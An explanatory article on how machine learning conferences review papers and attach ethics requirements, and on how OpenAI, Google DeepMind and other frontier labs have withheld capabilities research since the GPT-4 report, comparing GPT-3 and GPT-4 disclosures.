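# Frontier AI labs' retreat from publishing capabilities research, and what it leaves of conferences' influence

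## How machine learning research is published and what conferences require of authors

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by fitting themselves to data, and nearly all of today's artificial intelligence is based on it. Researchers in companies and universities have traditionally published their methods in papers. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did the same until about 2022, and other researchers could rebuild many of their strongest systems from what they published. In March 2023, OpenAI issued a report on its model GPT-4 that left out how it had built the model. Since then, most frontier labs have withheld the architecture, data and training methods of their leading systems. This withheld work is capabilities research, which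 makes AI systems able to do more, or do it at lower cost, as distinct from research on making them safe or understanding them.

Frontier labs' retreat from publishing capabilities research came only a few years after machine learning conferences began attaching ethical conditions to the papers they accept. How much effect those conditions can still have depends on how the field publishes its work, and some of its practices may seem odd to readers from other sciences.

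### Why conferences, and how a paper gets through one

In machine learning, a paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) is a finished publication, which other researchers cite and hiring committees count. In most sciences, a conference talk is a preview of a later journal article, which is the version that counts. Computer science has long given conference papers more weight than most sciences do, and machine learning gives them more weight than most of computer science does.

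Speed is a large part of the reason machine learning researchers publish at conferences. Journals have no fixed deadline for decisions, and rounds of revision can take more than a year, by which time a result in a fast-moving field may be out of date. A conference has to decide before its meeting opens. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the deadline for full papers at May 6 and the decision date at September 24, about twenty weeks later. DeepMind did publish some of its best-known results, including AlphaGo and AlphaFold, in the journal *Nature*. But between specialist journals and conferences, papers mostly move from the journals to the conferences. This December's NeurIPS meeting will include 88 papers that three journals have already accepted, so that more people see them (NeurIPS, 2026).

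Five leading conferences together published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026).

A group that wants to present a cheaper way to train language models at NeurIPS 2026 registers an abstract by May 4 and uploads the paper two days later. The paper can be at most nine pages long. It omits the authors' names because review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not learn each other's identities. Around the same time, the group will probably post a preprint, meaning a public paper without peer review, with names on the free online archive arXiv. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook permits this but warns against aggressive advertising while the paper is under review. Under the same rules, reviewers judging novelty give preprints the same standing as published papers.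 The group can therefore establish the date of its claim, and others can start using the method, before any reviewer has read the paper.

Under this year's NeurIPS timetable, reviewers then had from May 29 to June 25 to review papers. They score each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall mark from 1 to 6. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, writes a first summary of what might still change the outcome. The authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters but may not revise the paper. After more discussion, the area chair and a senior area chair agree on a decision, under the program chairs who run the whole process.

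If NeurIPS accepts a paper, the authors prepare a final "camera-ready" version and the conference posts the reviews publicly. At least one author must register, and someone must present the work in person, usually at a poster, in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris this December. NeurIPS may revoke the acceptance if nobody does. ICML dropped its attendance rule for 2026, so authors can now publish there without attending.

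Most submissions are rejected. NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of 21,575 valid submissions, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4% of 19,525. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two independent committees, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been repeated. A good paper can be rejected for no strong reason, but its authors can submit it to another conference a few months later.

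### Four kinds of document

A reader who wants to know how a company built a model may find any of four kinds of document, which can look similar.

| Document | Who checks it before release | What a reader can rebuild from it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Reviewers and an area chair whom the authors do not choose | Usually the method, and often the result, if the authors share code and data |
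| Preprint | Nobody checks the findings; arXiv's moderators look at topic and form | As much as the authors chose to include, often the same as in the later paper |
| Technical report | The company that wrote it | Anything from a near-complete recipe to almost nothing |
| System card | The company, sometimes with outside testers whose results it includes | Not the model: the subject is tested abilities, risks and safeguards, with little on training |

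Peer review does not guarantee that other researchers can reproduce the work. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to read 56,800 papers from the five conferences and record what each one documented. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From this they estimate that other researchers could reproduce 64% of the 2024 papers, up from 28% ten years before. The estimate is much less certain than the documentation figures because it relies on success rates from an earlier study, in which a team reproduced six of seven papers with both code and data and five of fifteen with data alone. Twenty-two papers are a small sample for a claim about a whole field. Even with full documentation, few readers can afford the computing needed to reproduce frontier work. Publication still serves much of its purpose, because they can check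 the reasoning and try the method on a smaller model.

Companies and journalists often use "open" to describe publication, disclosure and open weights, which are different things. *Publication* means making a method public in enough detail that other researchers can check it and build on it. *Disclosure* means telling the public or a regulator any fact about a model or its development, whether or not anyone could rebuild the method from it. *Open weights* means that anyone can download the model's learned parameters, the numbers that training produces.

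Grok-1 shows that a company can release open weights without publication and with very little disclosure. In March 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted the weights of this 314-billion-parameter language model along with code for running it. The company outlined the architecture but did not release the training code or describe the data. Anyone with enough hardware can run Grok-1, alter it or build a product on it, but nobody outside xAI can retrace how the company made it. The reverse also happens, when a company describes a method fully but keeps the weights to itself.

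### What a conference can ask of an author

For most of their history, the big machine learning conferences judged papers on technical merit and did not assess their consequences. NeurIPS changed this in 2020. Its *Call For Papers* that year required every submission to include a statement of its potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". The statement had to cover both good and bad outcomes, and it did not count towards the page limit. The organisers also reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for example if it had "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

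The conference introduced ethics review alongside the statement. In this review, people with expertise in ethics examine papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged. Its first form looked close to a veto. Michael Littman, speaking for the conference in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), said final acceptance of a flagged paper depended on a positive assessment by the ethics reviewers.

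Neither the veto nor the separate statement lasted as a rule. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss societal impact. As that year's program chairs, they replaced the compulsory section with a list of questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Authors could now discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, though within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Answering "no" to a question was not a ground for rejection. NeurIPS gave the example of leaving out error bars because they would have taken too much computing. Ethics reviewers still commented on papers but could not reject them; only the program chairs could do that, in extreme cases. The same year, *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*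 (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) gave authors and reviewers shared guidance on what to consider.

There is some evidence on the effects of such checklists, though it concerns documentation, not ethics. NeurIPS introduced a first, narrower checklist on reproducibility in 2019. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of NeurIPS papers with open code grew by 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 afterwards, so it made no visible difference. Growth in the share that specified the hardware rose from 0.81 to 11.74 points a year. One reading is that checklists work well for requirements authors can meet by adding a sentence and poorly for those that demand more of them. Authors also choose where to submit partly based on the requirements, and the comparison cannot rule out that this affected the results.

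The 2026 rules keep the shape of 2021. They take effect at different steps:

| Step | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Authors complete the checklist and follow the Code of Ethics | Authors write an impact statement and follow the research-ethics guidelines |
| Review | Reviewers and area chairs may flag a paper; ethics reviewers then comment | Reviewers and area chairs may flag a paper; ethics reviewers then comment |
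| Decision | Program chairs may reject on ethical grounds in extreme cases | Program chairs may reject on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
| Final version | Authors add funding, competing interests and a lay summary | Authors add a lay summary |

The strictest requirement in the table, that NeurIPS papers include the checklist, is also the most formal. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but typically not because of an unwelcome answer on it. Ethics also affects the ordinary scoring, since the top two marks on the 2026 review form are for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations". Reviewers can flag a serious problem under one of eight kinds of concern, including safety and security, deception and harassment, and human rights.

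Flagged papers went to ethics reviewers in a main round from July 6 to 20 and an emergency round that ran into August. NeurIPS (2026) describes the review as neither disciplinary nor punitive in its call for volunteers. The ethics reviewers recommend changes to reduce the risk, and rejection is rare. When papers have been rejected, the organisers gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

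The flags are based on the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. On harm to society, it prohibits two things outright: research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Nearly everything else is something authors "should consider", such as whether their technology could injure people, open security holes or help someone impersonate a public figure. Under the code, authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for its users.

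The group with the cheaper training method could meet these requirements easily, and ICML's more easily still. ICML still requires a separate impact statement, but it supplies two sentences to the effect that the work has many potential consequences and none needs highlighting. Authors may copy them word for word where the implications are the familiar ones of advancing the field. ICML's *Research Ethics* adds that authors may not need to address the risks of someone applying general-purpose methods in unforeseeable or speculative ways. This exemption is reasonable for a theorem about optimisation, but it also covers a good deal of capabilities research, where the method is general by design and the worry is about what others will later do with it.

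Two less conspicuous rules would be a bigger problem for a frontier lab. ICML expects authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the impact statement. Under the NeurIPS code, any submission should include enough information for others to reproduce its results, whether as code, data, weights or a description of the computing needed. ICML also considers reproducibility and the availability of code in its decisions. A company that will not disclose what it trained its best model on, or how, would have trouble meeting these terms and could avoid them most simply by not submitting.

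Conference rules don't oblige a lab to submit its research. The NeurIPS code covers research "submitted to NeurIPS", and ICML addresses its guidelines to "authors submitting their work". These duties apply to the paper, not to the author's employer. A researcher at a frontier lab can submit a study of how neural networks store facts and fill in its checklist honestly, while the model that colleagues are training stays outside the rules. The penalties are also designed for people who want to publish. For a breach of its code, NeurIPS can withdraw a paper's published status, tell the author's institution, pass names to sister conferences and impose sanctions at later meetings.

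A company can train a model, sell access to it and issue its own report without going through any of these steps or breaking any conference's rules. Because those rules don't apply to it directly, they could influence what it builds only through employees who still want a conference to accept their other work, or through someone else, such as a regulator or a customer, who adopts similar standards and can apply them to work that is never submitted to a conference.

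## What the GPT-4 report withheld, compared with earlier OpenAI papers

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, and the freedom to publish was part of what it offered its staff. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code" and that it would share any patents with the world. It made the announcement during that year's NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Many of the people it would want to hire were probably there.

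### OpenAI's statements on openness before GPT-4

OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, already expected privately that the openness would be temporary. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, he explained why in an email about an article on the risks of open AI research, which is reproduced at Internal Tech Emails. He reasoned that if AI began improving extremely fast (a "hard takeoff") and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, releasing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair,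 answered "Yup".

OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk sued, calling the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI picked emails that helped its defence, so they are a poor sample of what its staff thought in 2016. But this one shows that its research director had a safety argument for withholding research seven years before GPT-4. He also saw publishing partly as a way to hire people. If that was the main reason to publish, it would weaken once OpenAI could attract researchers by other means.

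OpenAI's public statements moved in the same direction, more slowly. On an undated early "About" page, from when it had 60 staff, OpenAI said that it published at top machine learning conferences and would not keep information private "for private benefit". In the long term, it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, went a little further. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Neither text gives competition as a reason for secrecy.

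OpenAI first withheld a model over fears of misuse with GPT-2, a language model, or program that writes by predicting the next piece of a text. In February 2019 it published a paper on GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and that OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text.

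OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 delayed the weights, but the company had already described the method. Outsiders knew enough about the training data to build an open imitation called OpenWebText.

OpenAI later monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, looking for signs of the misuse it had feared. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor GPT-3, reports a good deal of talk about misuse after the first GPT-2 release, but few experiments since then and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts also saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. It seems more likely that GPT-2 was never much use to criminals than that the caution worked, since the full model had been available for half a year when the GPT-3 paper came out.

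### GPT-3 and GPT-4 side by side

Brown and colleagues posted the GPT-3 paper as a preprint in May 2020 and presented it at NeurIPS that December. OpenAI released the *GPT-4 Technical Report* on March 14, 2023. Both models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer passes text, split into *tokens* (words or fragments of words), through a stack of layers. *Compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in training.

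| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Not given |
| Layers | 96 | Not given |
| Training data and mixture | 300 billion tokens: filtered Common Crawl 60%, WebText2 22%, Books1 8%, Books2 8%, Wikipedia 3% (rounded) | "Publicly available data (such as internet data)" and licensed data; no amounts or proportions |
| Compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Not given |
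| Hardware | V100 graphics processors in a Microsoft cluster; number not given | Not given, apart from thanks to Microsoft Azure |
| Training method | Next-token prediction, with batch size, learning rate and other settings | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning from human feedback; no settings |
| Named authors | 31 on the title page | "OpenAI" on the title page; long list of contributors by role at the end |
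| Peer review | NeurIPS 2020 | None |

A reader can check some of the GPT-3 figures against each other. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Correcting the parameters during training takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. Multiplying six by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives roughly 3.14 × 10²³ operations, the total in the paper. Anyone who knew the speed and price of a V100 GPU could then estimate what GPT-3 cost to train.

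Brown and colleagues also explained how they prepared the data. They started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained a simple classifier to recognise pages resembling a set of higher-quality texts. Filtering with it and removing near-duplicates left 570 gigabytes. They trained GPT-3 on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. They also reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the effect on each test and marked or dropped the doubtful results.

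OpenAI's GPT-4 report contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute ..." or training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with unnamed third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

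Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) later scored the omissions item by item. CRFM's *OpenAI: GPT-4* (2024) gave the model two points out of ten on training data, for describing how OpenAI curated the data and how it filtered out harmful content. The model earned one out of seven on computing and its environmental effects, for identifying the owner of the hardware. The standard is strict, and the GPT-3 paper would have missed some of the points too. For example, it names the type of processor but not the number used, which CRFM also requires.

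### What the GPT-4 report contained

The main text, excluding the system card and appendices, is mostly about how well GPT-4 performs. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported poor results, such as a rating below the fifth percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

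For each exam, OpenAI looked for questions that had been in the training data, ran a version without them, and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally been included in the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of the results. These precautions were sensible, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat them without the training data.

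The most technical section concerns forecasting. A training run of GPT-4's size is too expensive for much trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to know from small runs how the large one would turn out. Its measure was *loss*, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which was not part of the training data. It trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their results:

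L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the final loss and C is the compute. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. The other two constants, of which b is negative, determine how the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. With an invented value of −0.1 for b, using 10,000 times the compute would reduce the rest of the loss to about 40% of its previous value, because 10,000 to the power −0.1 is about 0.4.

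OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models that had used 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using partial results, and the actual loss was very close to it.

OpenAI made a similar forecast for HumanEval, a set of problems that call for short Python programs, this time from models that had used 1,000 times less compute. Pass rates on single problems are erratic, so OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over many problems. This average also changed steadily with compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which small models almost never solve, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group whose results OpenAI plotted and nearly as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

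These results are useful to other researchers as evidence that a company can predict parts of a model's performance before paying to train it. But OpenAI did not give values for a, b and c, and it set GPT-4's compute to 1 on its charts, so outsiders could not use the curve to make forecasts. OpenAI also chose quantities that are comparatively easy to forecast. Multiple-choice scores like those on MMLU are much harder to forecast, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to how much probability a model puts on the wrong answers.

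OpenAI was more forthcoming about its safety methods. The report includes a system card covering risks such as disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of weapons. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get dangerous answers out of the model, and OpenAI used their findings to train it to refuse requests such as how to synthesise dangerous chemicals. OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a grader in this training. The grader received a user's request, the model's answer and a written rubric, and classified the answer, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. The training then rewarded or penalised the model based on that classification. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

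That is enough detail for another company to try the technique. The report doesn't give that much detail about anything OpenAI did to make GPT-4 more capable.

The GPT-3 paper discussed risks in a section called "Broader Impacts". OpenAI would probably have written something similar even if NeurIPS, where the paper was submitted, had not made impact statements compulsory that year. The company had been discussing misuse publicly since GPT-2, and several of the paper's authors had worked specifically on threats, bias and policy. The GPT-4 system card, which no conference had asked for, is further evidence that OpenAI would have discussed risks without a conference requirement.

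The GPT-4 report largely dropped the topic of energy use. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues compared the model's training compute with GPT-2's and estimated that generating 100 pages of text could take around 0.4 kilowatt-hours. OpenAI disclosed neither the compute nor the energy used to train GPT-4.

### First reactions

Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at the data company Nomic AI, was among the first to notice the passage on omissions, and his Twitter thread about it spread widely. *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023), the version he reposted a week later, mainly criticizes the secrecy about training data. A model picks up the biases of the text it learns from, so people need to know what is in that text to decide where not to use the model. OpenAI's choices, he wrote, "make this impossible".

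Schmidt's example came from OpenAI's earlier disclosures. For GPT-2, OpenAI had selected web pages by the number of Reddit upvotes that links to them had received, and for GPT-3 it had used the resulting collection as a standard of quality when filtering Common Crawl. Others could imitate the datasets because OpenAI had described these methods. Nomic had just mapped OpenWebText, one such imitation, and Schmidt reported that it was "crazy easy to find awful stuff" in it.

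Researchers can look for bias in a model's answers without seeing its training data. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 complete sentences about 388 occupations and found that it was more likely to use male words for 83% of them. But without the data, outsiders can't trace such a result to its source or spot a problem that nobody has yet thought to test for.

Schmidt also doubted that competition and safety were the only motives, since hidden training data makes it harder for writers and artists to sue over the use of their work. A colleague had pointed out to him that OpenAI set the report in the NeurIPS template, so it looked like a conference paper, although OpenAI published it on its own website and listed itself as the author.

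This resemblance bothered William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of PyTorch Lightning, a popular open-source tool for training neural networks. In an interview with VentureBeat the day after the release, he said OpenAI had every right to protect its product from copying, but he objected to the report "masquerading as research". When academics report that their system beats another, he said, they also provide a way to check the claim, and "There's no way to validate that here." He also asked how ethics researchers were supposed to suggest fixes for a model without knowing how it worked.

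Falcon's first point needs qualifying, because outsiders could check GPT-4's scores. Anyone with access to the model could give it the same exam questions, and OpenAI released its testing software, Evals, as open source. But outsiders could not check whether the model had seen similar questions in training, or which part of its design had produced the improvement. Readers of a paper about a method usually want to know mainly what produced the improvement.

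Other researchers criticized omissions that have less to do with copying the model. In Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected that the report left out emissions and the hours worked by the people who rated GPT-4's answers.

### How sharp the break was

OpenAI's accounts of its training data had been incomplete for years. The GPT-3 paper describes Books1 and Books2, which made up about 16% of the training mix, only as "two internet-based books corpora", without identifying the books or their source. Falcon said that OpenAI was already protecting its data before GPT-4. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-3's weights, offering the model only as a paid online service. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, came with a blog post and no paper of its own.

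Even so, until 2022 a capable group could work out most of what it needed. Falcon said of OpenAI's earlier releases that they weren't fully replicable, "but you could make it happen if you knew what you're doing". He was speaking loosely, since in the same interview he credits OpenAI with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that other groups made, but other evidence supports him. Meta's OPT and the BLOOM project's model, both from 2022 and both cited in the GPT-4 report, are open models of about GPT-3's size. OPT's developers largely followed the architecture and settings in the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had also published a paper at NeurIPS 2022 describing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

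OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, number of layers, compute and training settings. OpenAI had disclosed these details for GPT-3, which allowed others to follow it. The GPT-3 paper had unexplained gaps, which a reader could take for ordinary vagueness. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it was withholding the details and gave competition as one of its reasons, after years of mentioning only safety.

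The lack of peer review for GPT-4 is weaker evidence of a break with OpenAI's earlier practice than it appears in the table. OpenAI released its papers on the first GPT in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019 without a conference. Of the four numbered GPT models up to 2023, only GPT-3 went through review at NeurIPS. Even in its more open years, OpenAI did not depend on conferences to launch its main language models, and other researchers still read and used the papers.

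The GPT-4 report still credited individuals. Its list of contributors is much longer than GPT-3's and names people for work as specific as "training run babysitting". Employees could point to it as proof of their part in a famous system without going through a conference.

In March 2023, Falcon thought OpenAI was the only large company to have gone this far. Google kept its models private, he said, "but they always write papers that you can replicate", even if only a handful of groups in the world had the means to do it. But Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Vice that research on large models seemed to be entering a "proprietary" phase, in which other companies would follow OpenAI's example.

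## How publication changed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Chinese labs

Google followed OpenAI within two months. Its May 2023 report on the language model PaLM 2 omitted the model's size and architecture, though Google had described the first PaLM in detail a year earlier. Meta kept publishing full accounts of its main models until 2024, and several Chinese companies still do so for most of theirs. Anthropic had never explained how it trained its leading models, so its practice changed less.

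The evidence for these changes varies in quality. Anthropic has a written policy, but for the other American companies, outsiders have to rely on omissions from company documents, remarks by named executives, and what staff tell journalists, usually anonymously. An omission from a technical report proves that the company withheld something, but it seldom shows who made that decision or why.

### OpenAI

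OpenAI kept publishing some research on reasoning after the GPT-4 report. In May 2023 it posted *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper about training a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. ICLR accepted the paper the following year. OpenAI also released the 800,000 human judgements it had collected for this training. The largest experiments started from GPT-4, which no outsider could retrain, but other groups could use the judgements with their own models.

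OpenAI released its next big advance in reasoning without a paper. The model, o1, came out as a preview in September 2024 and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, credited reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful reasoning. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against the compute used in training and in answering, but put no numbers on either compute axis. It did not describe the training problems, the rewards or the algorithm.

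OpenAI, which had withheld how it built GPT-4, also hid most of what o1 wrote while reasoning. Users saw a summary written by a model, although they paid for the hidden text too. OpenAI's stated reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of trouble. A competitor could have trained its own model on the full text, so hiding it helped protect the method.

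OpenAI disclosed somewhat more in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Users can read the models' reasoning in full. The model card describes the architecture in more detail than OpenAI had given for any main model since GPT-3. According to the card, the larger model has 36 layers and 117 billion parameters, of which it uses about 5 billion for each token, and its training took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. The card describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens" of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered to remove some dangerous material on biology and chemistry. OpenAI trained the models to reason with techniques similar to those it used for o3, a successor to o1, but it had not published those techniques. Anyone can run or alter gpt-oss, but the card doesn't give enough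 detail to train a similar model.

OpenAI has since begun publishing results from models it has not released. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It posted the proofs, and three former medallists graded them. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked how the architecture differed from earlier models and what each problem had cost. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI did not disclose these details.

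A much larger case began in September 2026, when OpenAI said that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Later that month it claimed to have solved more than 100 other open problems, without saying which. Mathematicians complained that they could not verify claims without proofs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An advisory group on mathematics and AI, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, urged companies to publish such results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and compute used. The group is described as independent, although Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed it.

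On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model on GitHub, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. These figures don't yield a success rate, because OpenAI released only the results it considered significant and a group can contain several proofs of the same result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups. For many proofs, OpenAI also supplied versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

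The release falls short of the advisory group's list. International Business Times reports that OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor the prompts. It did estimate the compute, at an average of about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking" per result, but only OpenAI can convert that unit into a number of operations. The prompts may matter less than they seem to. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. If so, most of the explanation for the results lies in how OpenAI trained the model, which it has not described.

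For mathematicians, though, this is full publication, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. Readers began checking at once. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised another 14, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version by then. But the capabilities research behind the manuscripts remains secret. OpenAI says it is working towards releasing the model but has given no date.

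### Google DeepMind

*Attention Is All You Need*, Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, is the usual example of how the company used to publish. The researchers presented it at NeurIPS that year and released code. They disclosed the architecture, the training settings and the hardware, including that the larger model took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors. OpenAI built the first GPT on the transformer a year later.

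DeepMind, the London lab Google bought in 2014, was then a separate group that mostly published in the same way. In 2021, *Nature* published its papers on AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and DeepMind later opened a free database of over 200 million predictions, as Engadget reported in *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*.

DeepMind's leaders had doubts about openness before ChatGPT appeared. In early 2022 the company published a study known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model outperformed its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, after training on more than four times as much text with roughly the same compute. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Time (*DeepMind’s CEO Helped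 Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, 2023) that an internal ethics board had discussed whether releasing the study would be unethical, since less careful companies could use it to build more powerful systems. DeepMind went ahead partly because others already knew about the finding.

In the same interview, published in January 2023, Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the industry might soon have to stop publishing so openly. He complained of "people who are reading but not contributing", including nation states. The GPT-4 report came out two months later.

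The first reported rule on publishing applied to Google's other AI research group, then led by Jeff Dean. Engström (2023), summarising a Washington Post story for the Swedish technology site Feber that May, wrote that Dean had introduced a rule that Google would turn its AI advances into products before publishing papers on them. The Post relied on unnamed people who knew of a staff meeting in February. On April 20, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the group that had produced the transformer, to form Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023).

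The PaLM 2 report came three weeks after the merger. In its April 2022 paper on the first PaLM, Google had given the number of parameters (540 billion), the amount of training text (780 billion tokens), the hardware (6,144 of Google's own processors) and a breakdown of the data by type (half was social media conversations). For PaLM 2, it disclosed that the largest model was much smaller than its predecessor and had used more compute, but gave no figures for either. The rule attributed to Dean would have delayed a paper until there was a product, but Google launched products based on PaLM 2 the same day as the report and still withheld the method.

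Google has treated Gemini, the model family that replaced PaLM, similarly. The first Gemini report, in December 2023, gave parameter counts only for the two smallest models, which run on phones. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 described it as a mixture-of-experts transformer, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, but did not give its size or the text Google had trained it on.

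The most detailed account of DeepMind's internal rules is a Financial Times article of April 1, 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, reports that DeepMind embargoes certain papers for six months and requires several approvals before publication. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, specifies that the embargo covers strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind blocked some papers outright, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

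A six-month embargo is longer than NeurIPS takes to review a paper, and it gives Google time to use a technique in Gemini before competitors read about it, but the public does eventually get the method. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more troubling claim. Scientists told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and also work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If that is right, DeepMind's published comparisons are a biased sample, and readers can't correct for the bias by waiting.

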